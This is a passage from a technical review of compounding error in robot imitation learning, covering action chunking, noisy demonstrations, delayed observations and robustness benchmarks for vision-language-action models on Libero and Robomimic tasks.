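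One step in their proof shows that the robot stays within a distance r of the demonstrator's path if, everywhere within r of that path, the learned action differs from the demonstrator's by no more than r(1 − ρ)/C. For r = 1 cm, ρ = 0.9 and C = 1, this limit is 0.1 cm per step. Outside alterations to the action count toward the limit along with the policy's own error. If the policy is typically off by 0.04 cm, a filter can change each action by up to 0.06 cm without breaking the guarantee. The robot may still recover from larger changes, but the theorem no longer ensures it.

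### How more complex policies avoid the growth

The lower bound of 1.05^H applies only to simple policies, and the construction used to prove it can fail if any one of the restrictions that define them is dropped. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose deviation is multiplied at each step by either ρ or −ρ, where ρ is now larger than 1 and the policy does not know the sign. A smooth deterministic policy adds some multiple k of the deviation, so at least one of ρ + k and −ρ + k lies outside the stable range of −1 to 1.

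A policy could also toss a coin at each step to decide whether to add or subtract ρ times the deviation. If it chooses correctly, the deviation drops to zero and stays there; otherwise, the deviation grows by a factor of 2ρ and the policy tosses again. The chance that a deviation remains after five tosses is only 1 in 32, but for ρ = 1.05 it would then be about 41 times its original size. Alternating between adding and subtracting always removes the deviation within two steps, but it requires the policy to keep track of time, which a simple policy does not do.

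The coin-tossing policy's randomness follows no smooth rule, because the size of its random choices depends on the state. Diffusion policies can represent this kind of distribution, which might give them an advantage even when the demonstrator always does the same thing, in addition to their ability to choose between two routes around an obstacle. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of policies with smooth averages and state-dependent randomness, either the error growth remains exponential or the execution error shrinks more slowly with n than the training error does, with the large errors confined to rare episodes.

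The experiments tested these ideas on a four-dimensional version of the hard construction, with 8,192 demonstrations and episodes of up to 32 steps. They measured how far each policy drifted in a direction where the demonstrator stays at zero. With regression, the drift grew quickly over the episode. It also got worse during training while the validation error was falling, so choosing a checkpoint by validation error would have given a bad one. The diffusion policy drifted less. Executing its actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the drift further, and the chunked versions showed no exponential growth.

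In the longer runs, random actions led to less drift than any learned policy. They produced larger deviations at the start, but these did not accumulate because the system is open-loop stable. The comparison makes random actions look better than they are, because drift doesn't measure whether the robot does what the demonstrator did. It does confirm that the errors grew because of how the learned policies reacted to them, since the robot's own dynamics would not have amplified them.

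### Chunks and noisy demonstrations as remedies

If harmful reactions cause the growth, then reacting less often should help. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. While a robot executes a chunk of actions, it takes no new observations, and on an open-loop stable system any deviation fades. The policy can enlarge the deviation only when it takes a new observation. Suppose that its reaction to each observation can at most triple the deviation, and that open-loop motion shrinks it by 10% per step. A chunk of 11 steps is then long enough for the deviation to shrink over each cycle, because 3 × 0.9^11 is about 0.94.

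In general, the required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants. Beyond that length, the squared deviation summed over an episode is at most the squared training error times a constant that does not depend on the horizon. This bound requires the robot to execute the chunk, so the theorem does not cover a policy that predicts 20 actions but executes only one before observing again.

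The theorem assumes that each chunk would stabilise some model of the robot, though not necessarily the real robot, and that the robot itself is open-loop stable. Ordinary training does not enforce the first assumption, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may hold because of how networks tend to generalise. They argue that the second usually holds for an arm whose policy commands gripper positions, because a fast low-level controller pulls the gripper to each commanded position and so removes earlier deviations. However, Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small errors and found that neither replaying the chunk nor replanning consistently shrank them.

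Zhang and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory both where it predicts that chunks help and where it predicts that they hurt. On Tool Hang, a hard assembly task from the simulated benchmark Robomimic, they trained policies on 100 runs by a deterministic network that saw the full state, so there were no human pauses to model and no hidden information. Executing slightly longer chunks still raised the success rate drastically, while predicting further ahead without executing more of the actions had a small and passing effect. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without a low-level position controller, chunks severely hurt performance.

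For robots like the runner, they recommend injecting noise during the demonstrations, as DART does, but in a single round of data collection and in only about half of the demonstrations. With smooth dynamics and a stable demonstrator's loop, the squared deviation over an episode of H steps is then at most a constant times

(H/σ²) × the squared training error on the mixed data,

where σ is the size of the noise. The growth with H is linear at worst.

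Noise in every direction of the action is enough, even though the state may have many more dimensions, because the policy's errors and the noise both reach the robot only through its actions. The noisy demonstrations therefore spread out most in the directions in which the robot amplifies disturbances most, so the policy gets the most examples of corrections where it needs them. The undisturbed demonstrations matter because noise also shifts the average path, and a policy trained on noisy runs alone can retain an error that no amount of data removes.

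On HalfCheetah, this method did about as well as DAgger and DART. Performance improved with noise of up to about 0.4 per motor, on a scale from −1 to 1, as long as the intended actions were recorded as the labels. When the noisy actions were used as labels instead, the policy failed badly. On a simulated humanoid, uniform noise was more reliable than DART's shaped noise, whereas Laskey and colleagues had found the opposite on their humanoid task. The undisturbed demonstrations may account for some of the difference, but neither experiment is enough to tell.

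These remedies only partly carry over to outside alterations. A filter changes the robot's actions, as the training noise did, but the noise changes direction from step to step and partly cancels, whereas a filter next to an obstacle keeps pushing the same way. In a loop that multiplies deviations by 0.9 at each step, random pushes of typically 1 cm produce typical deviations of about 2.3 cm, while steady pushes of 1 cm produce 10 cm. Training noise would prepare a policy for a steady filter only if it were several times larger than the filter's corrections or kept its direction for a while.

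Action chunks protect against a push only if the resulting deviation decays. With position commands, it may decay within a few steps. With displacement commands, the deviation persists, so f by itself has ρ = 1 and does not meet Zhang and colleagues' condition.

### Robots that neither forget nor amplify

Lazzati and colleagues analyse that intermediate case. They assume that two robots given the same action never move further apart, but need not move closer. They also assume that a small change in the state changes the policy's action by at most the same amount. Under these conditions, behaviour cloning with single actions can have an extra cost on the order of 2^H·ε.

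In their example, the demonstrator moves on a plane, going one unit up at every step. The cloned policy also moves one unit up but adds a sideways movement equal to ε plus its distance from the nearest demonstrated state. On the demonstrator's path that distance is zero, so the error is exactly ε. The policy's first step takes it ε sideways. Its second adds ε + ε, for a total of 3ε, and its third adds ε + 3ε, for a total of 7ε. After t steps the distance is (2^t − 1)·ε.

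With chunks of k actions, the policy reacts to its deviation only once per chunk, and the error growth is on the order of (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 20, this is 2^20 = 1,048,576 when k = 1 and 11^2 = 121 when k = 10. With k = 10, the policy adds ε ten times in the first chunk and ends up 10ε from the path. It then observes this distance and adds 11ε at each of the next ten steps, ending 120ε from the path. If ε is 0.01 mm, the final error is 1.2 mm with ten-action chunks and more than 10 metres with single actions.

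These are worst cases. At 20 commands a second, 20 steps is one second of movement, and for an episode of 400 steps even the bound for k = 10 has 42 digits. Chunks of a fixed length only slow the growth here, although they end it on Zhang and colleagues' stable systems. Commands that give absolute positions are also much safer here, since the next state hardly depends on the current one. In that case, Lazzati and colleagues estimate growth of about H²·ε for single actions and H²·ε/k for chunks, which is 400ε and 40ε for H = 20 and k = 10.

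### Acting on old observations

The usual explanation for the benefit of chunks is that they shorten the task, since a policy that decides every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same (k + 1)^(H/k) bound for a policy that decides at every step but uses the observation from k steps earlier. An older observation comes from a time when the robot had drifted less, so it looks more like the demonstrations. If δ_t is the deviation at step t, the proof gives

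δ_{t+1} ≤ δ_t + δ_{t−k} + ε.

For k = 10, the deviation after 20 steps is at most 65ε, about half of the 120ε that chunks of ten can reach. This requires the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the older observation about as well as from a fresh one. On Libero-90, the prediction error was in fact lowest with a delay of about ten steps, partly because human demonstrations contain pauses.

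Pauses do not fully explain why chunks outperform single actions. In several Libero-90 tasks, single-action policies predicted held-out demonstrations about as well as delayed policies did, yet chunks still raised the success rate considerably. The advantage of chunks also shrank with more data, from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 20 points with 50. Both findings fit the idea that chunks limit how far errors compound.

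The delayed policy outperforms chunks on Libero-90, but not on every benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent for policies that Lazzati and colleagues trained on human demonstrations. In the last column, the policy picks a random delay of zero to nine steps each time it acts.

| Task or suite | Single actions | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
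| Libero-Spatial | 58.1 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 |
| Libero-Goal | 62.7 | 96.5 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Libero-Object | 59.8 | 98.0 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay performs as well as chunking on Libero but worse on Robomimic, where it trails by almost 24 points on the Tool Hang task. Random delays close most of that gap. Lazzati and colleagues argue that chunking does better because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different earlier observations, so it works like an ensemble of predictors whose errors partly cancel out. A fixed delay uses only one of these predictors.

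The same comparison on a real Franka arm used 15 commands a second and three tasks: putting a carrot in a bowl, taking bread out of a toaster and putting a piece of sushi in a cup. Each method had 50 trials per task. The fixed delay did better than single actions but generally worse than chunks, while random delays matched or beat chunks. At 50 to 60 commands a second, which is π0's range, delayed policies could not replace chunks. People probably correct their movements only a few times a second, so at such rates many consecutive commands belong to one decision, and a chunk keeps them together.

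VLAs may have less to gain from action chunking. With single actions, π0.5, a successor to π0, succeeded in 91% to 97% of episodes on Libero-Spatial, Libero-Goal and Libero-Object, and chunks of ten raised this to 97% to 99%. Lazzati and colleagues suspect that someone had removed the pauses from its training data. The policy's errors came nowhere near exponential growth in undisturbed conditions.

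None of these experiments altered the robot's actions, and an alteration changes the argument for delays. An older observation is more reliable when errors build up gradually from a good start. After a sudden push, it is out of date, and the policy acts for the next k steps as though the push had not happened. Ignoring the push helps if the policy would have reacted badly to it. In Lazzati and colleagues' example, with the policy's own error set to zero, if a filter shifts the robot by 1 cm during the first action of a ten-step chunk, the robot stays 1 cm off for the rest of that chunk and is 11 cm off at the end of the next. A policy that observed at every step would have doubled the deviation 19 times. However, a policy that had learned the right correction could have started it on the next step, and chunking delays that correction by nine steps.

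## Measurements of how one altered action spreads

The theory of chunking assumes that a deviation fades while a robot executes a fixed sequence of actions. Goyal tested this in simulation by changing one action at a chosen state and tracking how far the robot and its surroundings were from where they would otherwise have been. This directly measures how one altered action affects later movement, but not whether the robot completes the task.

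### Two runs that differ in one action

Goyal used twelve manipulation tasks, four from each of three benchmark suites. Robomimic and MimicGen have tabletop tasks such as lifting a cube or hanging a tool on a frame, and RoboCasa has kitchen tasks such as opening a cabinet. The Robomimic and MimicGen policies were diffusion policies, each trained on one task. The RoboCasa policy was GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia.

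The simulator starts two runs from the same state and adds an error to one action in one of them. The error is about as large as the policy's typical prediction error on that task. In open-loop tests, both runs replay the same remaining actions, so only the physics of the robot and the objects can bring the runs closer together or push them further apart. In closed-loop tests, the policy observes and plans again in each run, so its reactions also affect how far apart the runs end up.

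A diffusion policy starts from random noise each time it plans, so two closed-loop runs would diverge even without an injected error. Goyal therefore uses the same random numbers in both runs, which means any difference between them comes from the error.

Let d_t be the distance between the two runs after t steps. Goyal fits a straight line to its logarithm,

log d_t ≈ c + λt,

so that each step multiplies the distance by e^λ. A positive rate λ means growth, and a negative one means that the runs converge. Goyal repeats the comparison eight times at each state and averages the rates. A state gets a label only if it passes two tests:

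1. The average rate must be large enough to double or halve the distance over the fitted steps. For a fit over 24 steps, this means above 0.0289 or below −0.0289.
2. The average must lie at least 2.365 standard errors from zero, the usual 5% criterion for eight measurements.

A state that passes both tests is unstable if the rate is positive and stable if it is negative. All other states are unresolved. On the cube-lifting task, for example, 543 of 2,485 demonstrated states passed the first test, and 97% of those passed the second. All the states that passed both tests were unstable.

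### Errors that rarely shrink

The table gives the shares of demonstrated states, in percent, when both runs replay the recorded actions.

| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unresolved, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unresolved, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 0.0 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
| Robomimic Can | 2.9 | 82.0 | 15.1 | 1.4 | 38.0 | 60.6 |
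| Robomimic Square | 1.5 | 70.6 | 27.9 | 1.5 | 36.1 | 62.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 1.4 | 67.4 | 31.3 | 1.2 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| MimicGen Coffee | 5.5 | 76.1 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 52.8 | 42.0 |
| MimicGen Nut Assembly | 4.7 | 75.2 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 53.7 | 40.1 |
| MimicGen Square | 1.6 | 68.6 | 29.8 | 1.4 | 34.9 | 63.7 |
| MimicGen Stack | 0.3 | 81.7 | 18.0 | 0.4 | 25.1 | 74.5 |
| RoboCasa Open Cabinet | 1.2 | 95.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 23.3 | 74.4 |
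| RoboCasa Open Drawer | 2.5 | 93.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 19.3 | 77.3 |
| RoboCasa Pick and Place | 0.1 | 94.0 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 14.5 | 84.7 |
| RoboCasa Sink Faucet | 1.0 | 92.3 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 14.2 | 84.5 |

Stable states are rare in every row. The other shares depend heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold for a label from a 1.5-fold to a threefold change in distance lowers the unstable share of Tool Hang states from 46.6% to 16.3% and the stable share from 4.1% to 0.2%.

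RoboCasa looks more stable over 24 steps mainly because its threshold for instability is higher, at 0.0433, which corresponds to a doubling in 16 steps. With a threshold of about 0.025, closer to the other suites', between 21% and 39% of its demonstrated states are unstable.

The much larger unstable shares in the eight-step columns come from the same runs. The distance grows quickly in the first few steps and then flattens, usually without shrinking. A short fit covers mostly the rise, while a longer one averages the rise with the flat part. A single rate therefore applies only to the steps used in the fit, not to a whole episode.

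The early growth alone does not contradict the theory, because the definition of exponential stability includes a constant C that allows a deviation to grow for a while as long as it fades later. Goyal seldom found this fading. Over 24 steps, the median fitted growth at demonstrated states ranged from about 18% on Coffee to 87% on Tool Hang.

Open-loop results were similar in the states the policies reached by themselves and in demonstrated states. On Lift, the median rate was 0.019 in the states the policies reached and 0.015 in demonstrated states. On Tool Hang, the rates were 0.021 and 0.026. The physics spread the effect of an altered action about equally in both sets of states, so any extra trouble in the states a policy reached would have to come from the policy's own reactions.

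### When the policy plans again

Replanning gives the policy a chance to correct the error, but Goyal found that it seldom clearly did. In closed loop, only 3 to 88 states per task were stable. Hardly any states went from unstable in open loop to stable in closed loop. Replanning often moved unstable states into the unresolved group, so it limited some of the error growth, but other states remained unstable.

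Goyal attributes this to the diffusion policies' training demonstrations, which contained no disturbances or explicit examples of recovery. Goyal recommends training on disturbed states together with the actions that recover from them.

Goyal also trained a network to predict the label from camera images and the robot's readings of its own position. For open-loop errors at demonstrated and policy-visited states, it distinguished growing errors from shrinking ones with a score (the area under the ROC curve) of 0.63 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Closed-loop labels were harder to predict because they also depend on what the policy does next. The score exceeded 0.70 in half of the cases that contained both labels, and some of those had only a few stable examples.

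### What the unresolved states could be hiding

Most states over 24 steps are unresolved because their rates were small, and rarely because the measurements were too noisy. Of the open-loop states that passed the size test in the 24-step fits, 90% to 99% also passed the statistical test.

A small rate can still matter in a long task. At λ = 0.02, a deviation grows by a factor of 1.6 in 24 steps, and at λ = −0.02 it shrinks to 0.62 of its original size. A state with either rate is unresolved. If these rates held for 200 steps, the first deviation would be 55 times its original size and the second would be below 2% of it. Goyal's curves flatten too soon to justify either projection, but the example shows why the unresolved share is not evidence that most states are safe or that most amplify errors.

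It does not refute the stability theory either, since a state with a rate of −0.02 still shrinks deviations, though slowly. But slow shrinking would require long chunks. Suppose again that the policy's reaction to each observation can triple a deviation. The fastest shrinking that still fails the size test on Robomimic is a rate of −0.0289. At that rate, a chunk would need 39 steps to undo the tripling, whereas Goyal's diffusion policies produce chunks of eight steps.

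On their project page, Zhang and colleagues expect objects to have rates close to these small ones. A position controller stabilises only the robot, and they describe the objects around it as "at worst marginally stable", meaning that a displaced object stays displaced but the displacement does not grow. Many of the unresolved states may fit this description, but the unstable ones do not, at least over the steps that Goyal measured.

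Goyal also injected only one error at a time, so how several alterations combine is still unknown. Goyal suggests that very short chunks might repeatedly expose the robot to the steep early growth, but did not test this. The measured rates may not hold for a safety filter's corrections, which are larger and repeated.

### A test with corrections from the demonstrator

If deviations seldom shrink during a chunk, the success of chunking needs a further explanation. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that long open-loop execution helps mainly by making up for a policy's short memory. As in the drawer task, a person acts on more than the one or two camera frames that most policies see. A policy that replans often can keep switching between movements that each look right at that moment, without finishing any of them.

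Zeng and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. Two scripted demonstrators provided the training data. The first chose its actions using only the current and previous states, matching the two frames the policy received. The second also had hidden plans, waited for up to 16 steps and sometimes repeated its alignment movements. The diffusion policies always predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of these the robot executed before taking a new observation.

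Executing a single action worked best with the first demonstrator, while executing an intermediate number worked best with the second and with human demonstrations. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between human demonstrators and demonstrators without memory.

Zeng and colleagues tested how much compounding error contributes by using HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which a person watches the policy and takes over when it goes wrong. If long open-loop execution helps mainly by limiting compounding error, the corrections should help most when the robot takes a new observation after every action, and the best number of actions to execute between observations should fall towards one.

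Their version was partly automatic:

1. A policy trained on 200 demonstrations ran until it had failed 50 times.
2. A person marked the moment at which each failed episode went wrong.
3. The simulator returned to that moment, and the scripted demonstrator completed the task from there.
4. Forty of these corrections joined the training data, and the policy trained for another 50,000 steps.

The experiment had three rounds for each of five settings (executing 1, 3, 6, 10 or 15 actions) and for both demonstrators. One person annotated all 1,500 failures.

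The best number of actions to execute did not shift noticeably for the demonstrator with memory, while the results for the one without memory slightly favored shorter execution. The corrections mostly fixed basic failures, such as missed insertions, but policies trained on the second demonstrator still got stuck repeating their alignment movements. Compounding error therefore had some effect in this task, but the demonstrator's memory had a larger effect.

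The first demonstrator gives the less confounded test because the second also hesitated during its corrections. The second demonstrator's new data may have reinforced the ambiguity that made the policy get stuck, while teaching it to recover from other errors.

### Why the experiments disagree

Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from chunks on Tool Hang, even with a deterministic demonstrator that needed no memory. This may be because they trained on only 50 to 100 demonstrations. When Zeng and colleagues reduced their own data to 100 demonstrations, executing four actions at a time became best even with the memoryless demonstrator. Increasing the data from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations shifted the preference only slightly towards shorter execution.

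Zeng and colleagues offer a second possible reason. The Tool Hang demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and discarding its failures may have made the remaining recordings look as if the demonstrator had memory.

On Libero-90, with at most 50 demonstrations per task, Lazzati and colleagues found that pauses did not fully explain the benefit of chunks, and that the benefit shrank with more data. These results also fit the idea that compounding error matters more when data are scarce.

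In the table-leg task, policies that executed many actions at a time often missed the socket or failed when the table top slid away. These failures became very infrequent when the policy replanned from a new observation after a few actions, because it could re-aim. Replanning evidently corrected errors there, but in Goyal's tasks it rarely made two runs converge. The results are compatible because Goyal's distance measures whether the robot returns to its original course, which is a stricter requirement than completing the task. Two runs can differ in timing or arm position and still both succeed.

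### Longer memory and altered actions

A policy with a longer memory might be able to finish a movement and still react to a disturbance. Zeng and colleagues found that, with 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, policies given two frames did best when executing six actions at a time, while those given 16 or 20 frames did best with one or two. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the best long-memory policies succeeded in 93.2% of episodes while executing fewer than four actions at a time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy.

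The same pattern appeared on two real tasks. In one, a two-armed robot had to shake exactly one pill out of a bottle. With two frames, it succeeded in 75% of trials when executing eight actions and in 50% when executing two. With eight frames and two actions, it succeeded in 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between 75% and 90% could be due to chance.

None of these tests altered the policy's actions at deployment, and a long memory could be a drawback when actions are altered. In a separate experiment with noisy demonstrations, Zeng and colleagues gave the policy only one frame and no velocity readings, because past movement would have carried traces of the noise. A filter's correction would leave similar traces. At ten commands a second, a policy that sees 16 frames would have the correction in its input for about a second and a half, even if the robot returned to a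 familiar position sooner.

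## Noise and delay in the commands of vision-language-action models

Goyal measured how a single injected error spreads, whereas benchmarks for VLAs disturb the robot throughout an episode and measure how often it still completes the task. Altered actions do more harm than altered images or instructions in one of these benchmarks and less in another. Both use the Libero tasks, where an action consists of seven numbers between −1 and 1. Six move and turn the gripper slightly from where it is, and the seventh opens or closes it.

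### Noise on every command

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested π0 and other VLAs under 17 disturbances. Five of these change the action after the policy has chosen it, and the rest mostly change the camera images, the instruction or the scene. Without disturbances, π0 succeeded in 96.0% of episodes. Its average success rate fell to 44.5% with altered actions, 62.6% with altered images, 74.8% with changes to the environment and 80.9% with altered instructions.

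The pattern of an alteration mattered as well as its size. Uniform noise, which adds a new random number between −0.04 and 0.04 to each component at every step, reduced success to 63.5%, while a constant offset of 0.03 reduced it to 23.0%. The two are similar in size at any one step, but the random numbers largely cancel over time and the offset accumulates. Without correction by the policy, the offset would add up to 3 units over 100 steps, and the uniform noise typically to about 0.23. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would also typically add up to 3 units over the same 100 steps, and it reduced success to 31.4%.

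The other two alterations are occasional but large. In one, each component has a 5% chance of jumping to an extreme value, and in the other it has a 5% chance of shifting by 1. Since each command has seven components, about 30% of commands are altered. π0 still completed just over half of the episodes.

Guo and colleagues also varied the strength of the noise, as a percentage of each channel's full range. π0's success rate fell to 52.4% at an action noise of 0.05 (2.5% of the range from −1 to 1) and to zero at 0.1. They conclude that action is the most fragile channel. The zero is hard to reconcile with their other results. The 52.4% is consistent with uniform noise, since slightly weaker uniform noise gave 63.5%. But uniform noise of 0.1 is much weaker than the Gaussian noise under which π0 still succeeded in 31.4% of episodes.

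The proposed explanation for the fragility is the quadratic bound on compounding error. The supporting evidence is that π0 was even less robust to altered actions on Libero-10, the suite with the longest tasks. But noise also has more chances to spoil a grasp in a longer task, so success would fall even if errors did not compound.

### Noisy, dropped and delayed commands

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report the opposite ranking in *LIBERO-MOR*. They ran seven VLAs through 22 disturbances of the images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position (proprioception), the actions and the scene. They tested each disturbance at three strengths, on 40 tasks with five random seeds per task. Including 200 undisturbed episodes per model, they ran 93,800 episodes in total.

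Their main measure is how much of a model's undisturbed success it keeps when disturbed. On average, the models kept 73.8% under changes to the scene, 60.8% under altered actions, 56.4% under altered instructions, 55.4% under altered images and 54.0% under altered proprioception.

The figure for actions combines three alterations with different effects. The models kept 70.2% of their success when commands were dropped, about 65% with Gaussian noise and 47.7% with delay. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of four of the models from the weakest to the strongest setting.

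| Model | Undisturbed | Noise of 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.1 | 5 / 10 / 20% of commands dropped | Delay of 1 / 3 / 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 73.0 / 73.5 / 68.5 | 73.5 / 76.5 / 72.5 | 72.5 / 63.5 / 35.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 66.0 / 68.0 / 64.0 | 70.0 / 69.0 / 66.0 | 65.0 / 55.0 / 42.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 63.5 / 59.0 / 51.0 | 64.5 / 70.0 / 64.0 | 59.0 / 44.0 / 14.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 51.5 / 50.0 / 44.5 | 54.0 / 56.0 / 49.5 | 51.0 / 34.0 / 15.5 |

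Delay is the only disturbance whose harm rises steeply as it gets stronger. A dropped command becomes a zero action, so the gripper stays where it is for one step. It falls behind schedule but remains close to the path the demonstrations cover, so the policy can continue from there. This probably explains why losing a fifth of the commands does little more harm than losing a twentieth.

π0.5's success rate fell suspiciously far at the weakest settings. It dropped 24 points with noise of 0.01 and no further with noise of 0.05. Light image compression, at JPEG quality 90, also lowered it by more than 20 points. The policy succeeded in 75.5% of episodes with one unrelated object in the scene, but in 93.0% with five. Some other difference between the disturbed and undisturbed episodes may be lowering success by about 20 points. If so, weak noise and dropped commands hardly affected π0.5. The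 evidence for an effect of delay is stronger, because the fall from 72.5% to 35.0% compares disturbed episodes with each other.

### Why the rankings differ

Noise set as a percentage of a channel's full range affects images and actions differently. Noise of 5% shifts a pixel by about 13 grey levels out of 255, and a network that receives tens of thousands of pixels can average much of this out. Noise of 5% on an action changes the movement directly. Comparing the two at the same percentage therefore makes the action channel look fragile. Chen and colleagues instead set separate strengths for each disturbance, so their ranking depends on whether, for example, covering 40% of the image is comparable to delaying commands by five steps.

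The averages also depend on which disturbances each study includes. Guo and colleagues include a constant offset to the actions but not delay or dropped commands, while Chen and colleagues include delay and dropped commands but not an offset. If delay were the only action disturbance in Chen and colleagues' study, action would be the most fragile of their five channels, at 47.7%. Their other two action disturbances average about 67%, well above images, instructions and proprioception.

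The two benchmarks also differ in how they disturb the other channels. In one, covering part of the image left the seven models with 32.7% of their original success rate, the worst result of all 22 disturbances. Guo and colleagues have no equivalent test, and their motion blur was so mild that π0 still succeeded in 93.7% of episodes. They also do not disturb proprioception, which was the weakest channel in the other benchmark. They count a 200-newton push against the robot, under which π0 succeeded in 37.1% of episodes, as a change to the environment, although it affects the movement much as an altered action does.

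The two groups also tested different models. Guo and colleagues compared π0 with two models that predict tokens, its variant π0-FAST and the older OpenVLA. OpenVLA succeeded in 25.4% of episodes under uniform noise of 0.04. Its successor OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous action chunks, reached 59.0% in the other benchmark under noise about twice as strong, but it also performs better when undisturbed. Among the seven newer models, altered actions did less harm than altered images, instructions and proprioception in four of them, but not in UniVLA, CogACT or Nvidia's GR00T N1.7.

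### Why a late action is an altered action

A delayed command was meant for an earlier state, so delay can make even a correct policy fail. If a gripper starts 8 cm from its target and the policy always commands a movement of half the remaining distance, then without delay the distance shrinks from 8 cm to 4, 2 and 1. If each command is instead based on the position three steps earlier, the distance goes from 8 to 4, 0, −4, −8 and −10 cm, because the robot is still executing commands meant for a distance it has already covered. It later swings back to 12 cm on the side where it started, and the swings keep growing. Every command was right for the position the policy observed, so the failure doesn't require an out-of-distribution state, although swings of this size would soon lead to one.

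The mismatch also affects VLAs that execute ten actions at a time, although they react less often than this simple rule. With a delay of five steps, five commands are still on their way to the robot when the policy takes a new observation. These commands move the gripper before the first action of the new chunk takes effect, so the chunk starts from a different position than the one it was computed for.

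Delays of this length are realistic. Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Act While Waiting* that some open models take more than 300 milliseconds to generate actions. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) cites estimates that π0's delay would be about 273 milliseconds with a distant server and a 4G connection, or 13 steps at 50 commands a second.

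Agouzoul also tested SmolVLA, a small VLA, on four Libero suites. The policy received an observation from up to 20 steps earlier, and the robot executed the resulting action chunk from its first action. Success fell from about 61% without delay to between 10% and 12% with a 20-step delay. One remedy was to add a small network that uses the latest observation at every step to correct the next action of the old chunk. With it, success fell only from about 70% to about 58%.

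Training can also prepare a policy for delay, as it did for the delayed policies of Lazzati and colleagues. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) reports that training a VLA's action-generating component with the delays it will face at deployment raised the success rate by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points.

### Latency with moving targets

In the tests so far, the scene mostly stays still while the policy computes. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) moves the targets at up to 0.2 metres per second in four Libero tasks. Its basic setting is synchronous execution, with five actions per chunk at 20 commands a second, so a latency of 100 milliseconds adds a pause of two steps. Each success rate comes from 200 episodes.

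In Wen and colleagues' tests with almost motionless targets, even a 200-millisecond delay changed π0.5's success by only a few points. Chen and colleagues found far more harm from a delay of five steps, which would be 250 milliseconds at this rate, with the same model and also on Libero tasks. The likely reason is that Wen's robot waits for each new chunk, so it is still where the policy last observed it when the chunk arrives. Wen and colleagues also extended the time limit to make up for the pauses. Delay alone seems to do little harm in a still scene as long as each action is carried out in the state it was computed for.

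Latency reduced success much more when the target moved at 0.1 metres per second. A latency of 100 milliseconds lowered π0.5's success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% at setting a bowl down on a moving plate, and from 86.5% to 74.0% at grasping a bowl from a moving cabinet.

Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to old observations and to pauses. If the robot executes H actions per chunk and the latency is L steps, the average time between an observation and the actions based on it is

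(H − 1)/2 + L steps.

For H = 5, this is two steps without latency and four steps (200 milliseconds) with 100 milliseconds of latency. The plate moves 2 cm in 200 milliseconds, and the robot has to put the bowl down within a 3 cm zone around the plate's centre. Dropping a package into a moving basket allows much more error because the opening is 12.2 cm wide. In that task the pauses matter more because they slow the arm and it falls behind the basket.

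Asynchronous execution removes the pauses. At a latency of 200 milliseconds, it raised success in the basket task from 48.5% to 81.5% for π0.5 and from 57.0% to 92.0% for another VLA, MolmoAct2, but only from 30.0% to 32.0% for GR00T N1.7. In these tests, the robot skipped the first actions of each new chunk, which were meant for the time that passed while the chunk was being computed.

More frequent observation also helped when the latency was short. With a latency of 50 milliseconds, the policy could switch to a new chunk at every step. When the plate moved at 0.125 metres per second, π0.5 set the bowl down in 70.0% of episodes this way, compared with 51.5% for chunks of five actions with no latency. According to the theory of action chunking, frequent replanning can amplify errors, but a policy has to observe often to follow a moving target.

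Wen and colleagues also found that latency affects success much as a faster target would. They predict success at speed v from the success without latency at speed λ·v, where

λ = 1 + a·(s − s₀)/s₀ + b·I/H.

Here s is the average age of the observations, s₀ is its value without latency, and I is the number of idle steps per chunk. a and b measure how sensitive a policy is in a given task to old observations and to pauses. For π0.5 and the plate, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. A latency of 100 milliseconds doubles the age of the observations and adds two idle steps for every five actions, so λ = 1 + 0.33 + 0.32 × 0.4 ≈ 1.46. The robot performs as if the plate were moving at 0.146 metres per second instead of 0.1. For grasping, λ is about 1.26. Predictions for π0.5 were typically off by 5.7 percentage points.

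The formula worked less well for GR00T N1.7, which was also sensitive to where the plate started. The model succeeded about 97% of the time on the original layouts, but when the plate started elsewhere on its path, it set the bowl down successfully in only 56.0% of episodes, even with no latency and the plate almost still.

### Starting from an unfamiliar pose

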